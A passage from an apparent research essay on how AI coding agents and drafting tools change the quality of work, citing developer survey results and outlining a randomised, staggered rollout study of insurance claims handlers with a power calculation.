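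The work has also changed. In 2024, an assistant typically suggested a few lines of code or answered a question. In late 2026, agents often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day, and the developer reviews the result. In surveys cited by Wu and colleagues, 31% of developers used agents in 2025 and 59% did in April 2026, though the second survey was smaller.

In Wu and colleagues' survey from August and September 2026, 83% of the developers who answered said that agents had reduced their workload, and 72% said that coding had become more enjoyable. But 63% found at least half of ten kinds of supervision very or extremely demanding, such as understanding code they had not written or keeping track of changes across files. Half of all respondents said both that their workload had fallen and that at least five of these activities were very demanding, so an older questionnaire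 that asked only about workload would have counted them as better off.

Developers who found it more demanding to monitor agents while doing something else were more likely to say that agents had reduced their job satisfaction (a correlation of 0.34). One developer wrote that moving from writing code to reviewing it "changes how engineering fatigue feels over a long work week". The survey cannot show which came first, because people who already dislike the new way of working may find all of it more tiring.

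Developers now also have to approve or refuse agents' requests to run commands, open files or change settings, a task that a questionnaire from 2024 had little reason to cover. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. This matters for decent work if an employer holds developers responsible for what an action does, because a command can delete data without leaving any trace in the code they review.

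AI also makes survey answers less trustworthy. Wu and colleagues received 583 submissions and kept 203. They removed most of the others because people had answered too fast, but five submissions contained statements that they came from bots or language models, and an open answer in another began "A strong survey response would be:".

Researchers can make their results useful for longer, even as tools change, by recording how the work was arranged as well as which product was used. This includes who writes the first version, how long the system works before someone checks it, what the person may change and who is responsible for mistakes. Before ChatGPT's release, annotators told Partnership on AI that hunting for a tool's errors is painstaking, and this may still be true for someone who corrects an agent's work today. By contrast, an estimate of how many minutes a 2024 chatbot saved is unlikely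 to be of much use.

### A study that would meet most of these objections

Suppose several insurers plan to introduce a drafting system for 400 claims handlers in 40 teams, and researchers persuade them to start ten teams every three months, in random order. After six months, 20 teams have the system and 20 do not. Because chance alone decided which teams got it first, the handlers' enthusiasm for the system did not affect who had it.

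| When | What the researchers collect |
|---|---|
| Before any team starts | Each handler's tasks and the time they take; ratings of every task and of the whole job; pay, hours, safety, security and voice at work, each compared with its own minimum; ratings of the vignettes |
| Every three months | The same questions, plus the authorship questions about one letter from that week |
| Throughout | The version of the system, targets, monitoring, and how often handlers change or overrule a draft |
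| When someone leaves | An interview about why, and the same questions about the next job or about being out of work |
| Once a year | Hiring figures, a survey of unsuccessful applicants, and an audit of the supplier's data workers |

Interviewers would also talk to some handlers in each team, particularly those whose task ratings and job ratings moved in opposite directions. Handlers would answer the quarterly questions in person or by phone, so that no AI could answer for them. The researchers would not share the answers with the employer, because a handler who fears her manager will read them may report more freedom than she has.

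Such a study could detect moderate changes but not small ones. With 200 handlers in each group, the usual formula for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference gives

smallest detectable difference = 2.8 × √(2 / 200) = 0.28 standard deviations

The true figure would be somewhat higher because people in the same team share a manager and tend to give similar answers, though using each handler's earlier answers would lower it. By the same formula, a study would need more than 6,000 handlers in each group to detect a loss of meaning as small as the one Nikolova and colleagues estimated for robots, about a twentieth of a standard deviation. A finding of "no clear effect" among 400 people would therefore not show that the effect is zero.

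The insurers that agree to take part may treat their staff better than most insurers do. Handlers still waiting for the system know it is coming and may already feel less secure or less needed, which would make the system's effect look smaller than it is. The supplier may also replace the model halfway through. Researchers could treat the new version as a separate change and compare its users with teams that have no system, but after a year every team would have the system. To keep that comparison, the insurers would have to make some teams wait longer, and they may refuse if the drafts are saving them money.
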